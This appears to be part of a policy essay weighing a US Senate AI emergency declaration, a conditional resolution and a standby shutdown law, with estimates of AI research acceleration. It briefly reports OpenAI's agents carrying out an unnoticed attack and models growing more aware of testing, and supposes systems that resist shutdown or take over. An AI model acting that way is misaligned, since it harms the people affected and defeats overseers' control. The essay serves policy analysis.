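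The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain.

METR also examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but was very unsure of that number. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion either.

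Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi is less certain, and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

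The evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed its own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a given, fairly low success rate had at least roughly doubled. If that length had doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of 3.4 over the period, but these figures are too coarse to show whether it grew that much.

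In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at a stricter standard, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. He finds that it grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He also argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November results partly support him. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

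Both views could be right, because AI could be improving very quickly at coding and mathematics while remaining poor at choosing what to research. The main question is whether a fast takeoff requires AI to have good judgement, or whether human researchers can supply the judgement while AI does everything else much faster.

### What the developers have delayed

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Common Dreams (2026) overstated this when it reported that the company was halting development of its most advanced models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees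 to safety work.

The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to make future models more capable. Smaller research projects continue, and the company will delay pre-training further if its safeguards aren't good enough in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

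Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the new one. In its October share filing, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month. The author still believes the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

OpenAI announced no new delay that day. Its leaders called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also cited the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month too. Its head of safety systems said in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

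These delays give lawmakers little extra time. A nine-month legislative process is more than six times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. The company may not be willing to wait much longer alone, since Amodei says leading American developers are often only a few months apart. He puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months, so even if every American company delayed together, the whole lead could be gone before Congress finished.

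### How long lawmakers take

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. On 3 September, 49 days later, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced "forthcoming legislation" to ban superintelligence. Gioino reported that the bill was still in committee when Sanders spoke in the Senate on 2 December, 139 days after the disclosure.

Writing a bill can be quick, but finding the votes for it takes time. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a week after the disclosure, though they may have started work on it earlier, and it hasn't passed.

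Nine months would be quick for a bill as contested as Sanders's, and if Congress started in January, it would finish in October 2027. If it also gave officials 90 days to write rules, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, the process would take a year. The table shows how much the length of tasks that AI can do would grow in each period. The first and third rows allow for the 10% uncertainty in the doubling time, and the last uses METR's older estimate for 2019 to early 2025.

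| Doubling time | 139 days | Nine months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 10.1 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 4.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.4 months | 2.1 times | 4.1 times | 6.6 times |
| 7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |

With a four-month doubling time, if AI models could do a two-day job when Sanders reintroduced his bill, they would be able to do a job of nearly ten days by the time it passed. The table suggests that Congress could easily pass a law written for systems that were already out of date. It doesn't show that AI would be 4.8 times as dangerous, because danger depends on what the tasks are and what safeguards exist.

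Congress can move much faster in a crisis that everyone can see. It passed the $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and a $2 trillion relief law two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Treasury officials had already written a plan, called "Break the Glass", in April 2008. Lawmakers could prepare for an AI crisis in the same way, but if only staff at AI companies could see the danger, Congress might spend the first weeks arguing about whether there was an emergency.

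### Declaring now or waiting

A chamber with enough votes can adopt a one-sentence declaration in an afternoon. A law that lets officials shut down an AI system needs careful drafting, approval by both chambers and the president, and probably a set of rules. Lack of time is therefore a much better reason to pass the law early than to make the declaration early.

Supporters could reply that a law won't have the votes until something changes members' minds, and that a declaration might do that. But the evidence that a vote would raise public attention much is weak, and a party-line vote could make Republicans harder to persuade. Sanders told the Senate that he "would rather be safe than sorry". That is a good reason to build safeguards against a danger that may never arrive. A declaration alone wouldn't make anyone safer, so his argument supports one only if it makes those safeguards more likely.

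Waiting might not make the evidence clearer, though people who want to wait usually expect it to. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of when people are testing them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Some of the best evidence already exists, but the public isn't allowed to see it. A legislature that waits should use the time to make companies disclose more. OpenAI itself thinks the law should require AI companies to report signs that AI is speeding up their research.

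The other reason to wait is to save the word "emergency" for later. Under the assumptions used earlier, one false alarm would cut the credibility of the next declaration from 67% to 51%. A rough calculation shows how this might weigh against the need to hurry. Suppose a declaration now would raise the chance of having an emergency law ready by three percentage points if a fast takeoff began within two years. If none did, suppose the declaration would look like a false alarm and reduce the chance of a good response to a later takeoff by five points, and that a later takeoff would have a 50% chance of happening.

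If q is the chance of a fast takeoff within two years, declaring now is better when:

3q > 0.5 × 5 × (1 − q)

That is true when q is above about 45%, or above 71% if the declaration would add only one point instead of three. These numbers are invented, and different ones could easily reverse the result. But they help explain why two senators who agree about what declarations do could still vote differently, because one agrees with Christiano about timing and the other with Naam.

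A sensible plan should work for both senators. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. This favours a resolution that starts work immediately but that members can renew, strengthen or drop after a year.

A vote in the first months of 2027 would be far from the next federal election, so fewer people would suspect sponsors of holding it to win seats. Sponsors could also finish a text early and wait to use it until an incident made undecided members willing to listen. That would save drafting time, but waiting is risky if the first serious incident is also the last chance to act.

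### Three draft texts

The drafts below are for the US Senate in January 2027. They are written for comparison and nobody has introduced them.

**Text A: a bare declaration.** This would be a simple resolution.

> *Resolved,* That the Senate declares that advanced artificial intelligence is an emergency.

**Text B: a conditional resolution.** This would also be a simple resolution.

> *Resolved,* That the Senate:
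>
> 1. finds that advanced artificial intelligence poses a serious risk to human life and national security, but does not now declare an emergency;
> 2. will vote, within seven days after the Commerce Committee reports that either of these conditions has been met, on whether to declare one:
>    (a) an AI system has kept operating for 24 hours after its developer tried to stop it; or
>    (b) an independent evaluator with access to a developer's internal records has found that the developer's models are improving more than twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, even at the low end of the evaluator's estimate;
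> 3. directs the committee to report by 1 July 2027 on both conditions and on the legislation it recommends; and
> 4. may declare an emergency sooner if another event of similar gravity occurs.
>
> This resolution expires on 31 December 2027.

**Text C: a standby law.** This would be a bill, and it doesn't use the word "emergency".

> If the Secretary of Homeland Security finds, on written evidence, that an AI system has escaped its developer's control or is likely to do so within days, the Secretary may order the developer to stop training or running it. This power covers systems that a developer uses only internally. An order ends after 30 days unless Congress extends it by joint resolution, but the Secretary may issue a new one on evidence of a new or continuing danger. The developer may challenge an order in a federal appeals court, which must rule within seven days.

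The conditions are the hardest part of the conditional resolution to write. The July attack would probably not have met condition (a), because OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing, and there is no report that the agents kept going for a day after OpenAI tried to stop them. Senators who think the July attack was an emergency should choose a lower threshold, and it's better to argue about that before the vote than during the next incident.

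Condition (b) is not met either, because it uses the low end of METR's estimate, which is 1.3 for Anthropic, rather than the central estimate of about two. Using the low end makes it less likely that one uncertain estimate would trigger a vote. A company could keep the condition from being met by shutting evaluators out or redacting their findings. Sponsors could close this loophole by having the committee treat a refusal of access as a reason to hold the vote.

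A simpler condition would be a time horizon, such as 100 hours, but horizons can't be measured accurately enough. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 100 hours might really be at 43 or 230. With a four-month doubling time, the Senate could hold its vote nearly five months too early or too late.

Another candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Pachocki (2026) proposes it as a shared basis for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to The Free Press Journal, GPT-4's log perplexity was about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit they won't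 cross until they can monitor their models better.

A perplexity limit would give a warning before anything goes wrong. But a model's score depends on which text it has to predict, and OpenAI's figures come from its own test set. The Senate could add a limit once companies agree on a common test and an independent party runs it.

### How the texts compare

| | Bare declaration (A) | Conditional resolution (B) | Standby law (C) |
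|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Probably the most on the day | Less on the day, but more when the committee reports | Depends on how hard companies and the president fight it |
| Breadth of support | Limited by the word "emergency" | Probably the widest | Hardest to pass, but already has some support from both parties and industry |
| Legal effect | None | None outside the Senate | Lets an official order a shutdown |
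| Follow-through | Nothing is due | The committee has a task and a deadline | Officials need staff, evidence and the will to act |
| Later credibility | Most at risk from quiet years | Less at risk, unless the conditions are met and the Senate does nothing | Little risk until an official orders a needless shutdown |

The judgement about attention is one of the least certain. "Senate declares AI emergency" is a better headline than "Senate finds serious risk", but experiments on climate wording suggest that the stronger word has little effect on readers. A committee report in July might get more useful coverage than the original vote if it contained new evidence, but almost none if it didn't. A fight over the standby law could attract more attention than either resolution because companies would have something to lose.

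The conditional resolution should be easier to support for a Republican who thinks AI is dangerous but doesn't want to contradict Trump by calling it an emergency. A Democrat who thinks the emergency has already begun might find it too timid. Sponsors could gauge support by showing all three texts to undecided senators' staff before choosing one.

The standby law may have more support than it first appears to. The AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican co-sponsor, and Amodei now wants a law with similar powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for such a law, including tests, embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves itself. Mynavi News reports that authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to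 improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.

His support would help with senators who worry about harming the industry, but it could fade once Congress started on the details. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in many areas, which may put off Republicans who prefer a single national standard.

Some people who fear a fast takeoff would think the standby law far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A 30-day order could stop one runaway system, but it wouldn't settle whether to pause AI development.

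The comparison of **legal effect** is the most certain, because only the standby law would give anyone a new power over an AI company.

A deadline makes follow-through more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The Commerce Committee could miss its July date, much as Congress has neglected its reviews of national emergencies, or it could publish a few bland pages. Reporters and voters would at least know about either failure, whereas with the bare declaration they would have no date to ask about. The standby law could also fail if the secretary never used it.

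Published conditions should make later declarations more credible by reducing false alarms, but they could also make the Senate miss a real emergency. In the earlier formula, with a 10% prior chance of an emergency, suppose the conditions cut the chance of a false declaration from 5% to 2% and the chance of a correct one from 90% to 70%. A declaration's credibility would rise from 67% to about 80%, but the Senate would stay silent in 30% of emergencies instead of 10%. This might be a bad trade-off in a fast takeoff, so the draft lets the Senate act on other events too. That exception weakens the promise to reserve the word, and there is no way to avoid the trade-off entirely.

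The conditional resolution could do more harm than the bare declaration if a condition was met and senators then voted no, or found an excuse not to vote. They would have said in advance what would worry them and then shown that it didn't. Sponsors should choose conditions they would act on, even if that leaves only one.

The two resolutions are alternatives, but either could be combined with the standby law. For example, the Senate could pass the conditional resolution in January and have the committee produce a shutdown bill by July. Members might treat the July deadline as permission to do nothing before then, so sponsors who already have the votes for a law should skip the resolution.

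### When the bare declaration is still best

A minority that can't pass a law may also be unable to make the conditional resolution work, because it doesn't control the committee that would write the report. In Gioino's account, Jim Himes, the Democrat who is set to lead the House Intelligence Committee in January, objected when Republicans shut the committee out of closed-door interviews with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had to wait for a majority before he could run the inquiry himself.

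From January, Republicans who worry about AI will be in the minority. A few of them could introduce a one-sentence declaration to show where they stand and invite others to join. The list of co-sponsors would be useful even if Democratic leaders never scheduled a vote. Democrats will need a declaration less because they will control the committees.

A city or county council may have similar reasons to prefer a single-sentence declaration. It can't shut down a model in another state and has no evaluators inside AI companies, so a standby law or a set of technical conditions could be mostly symbolic. With a single sentence, the council would at least be honest that it is stating an opinion.

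The bare declaration could also be the right text during a crisis. If an AI system had already disabled hospitals and its developer couldn't stop it, naming conditions for a future vote would be pointless. If Congress had already passed a standby law, the declaration could give a hesitant secretary political support for using it that day. If it hadn't, senators could still adopt the declaration within hours while their staff worked on a bill to grant emergency powers, provided that nobody thought the declaration itself granted them.
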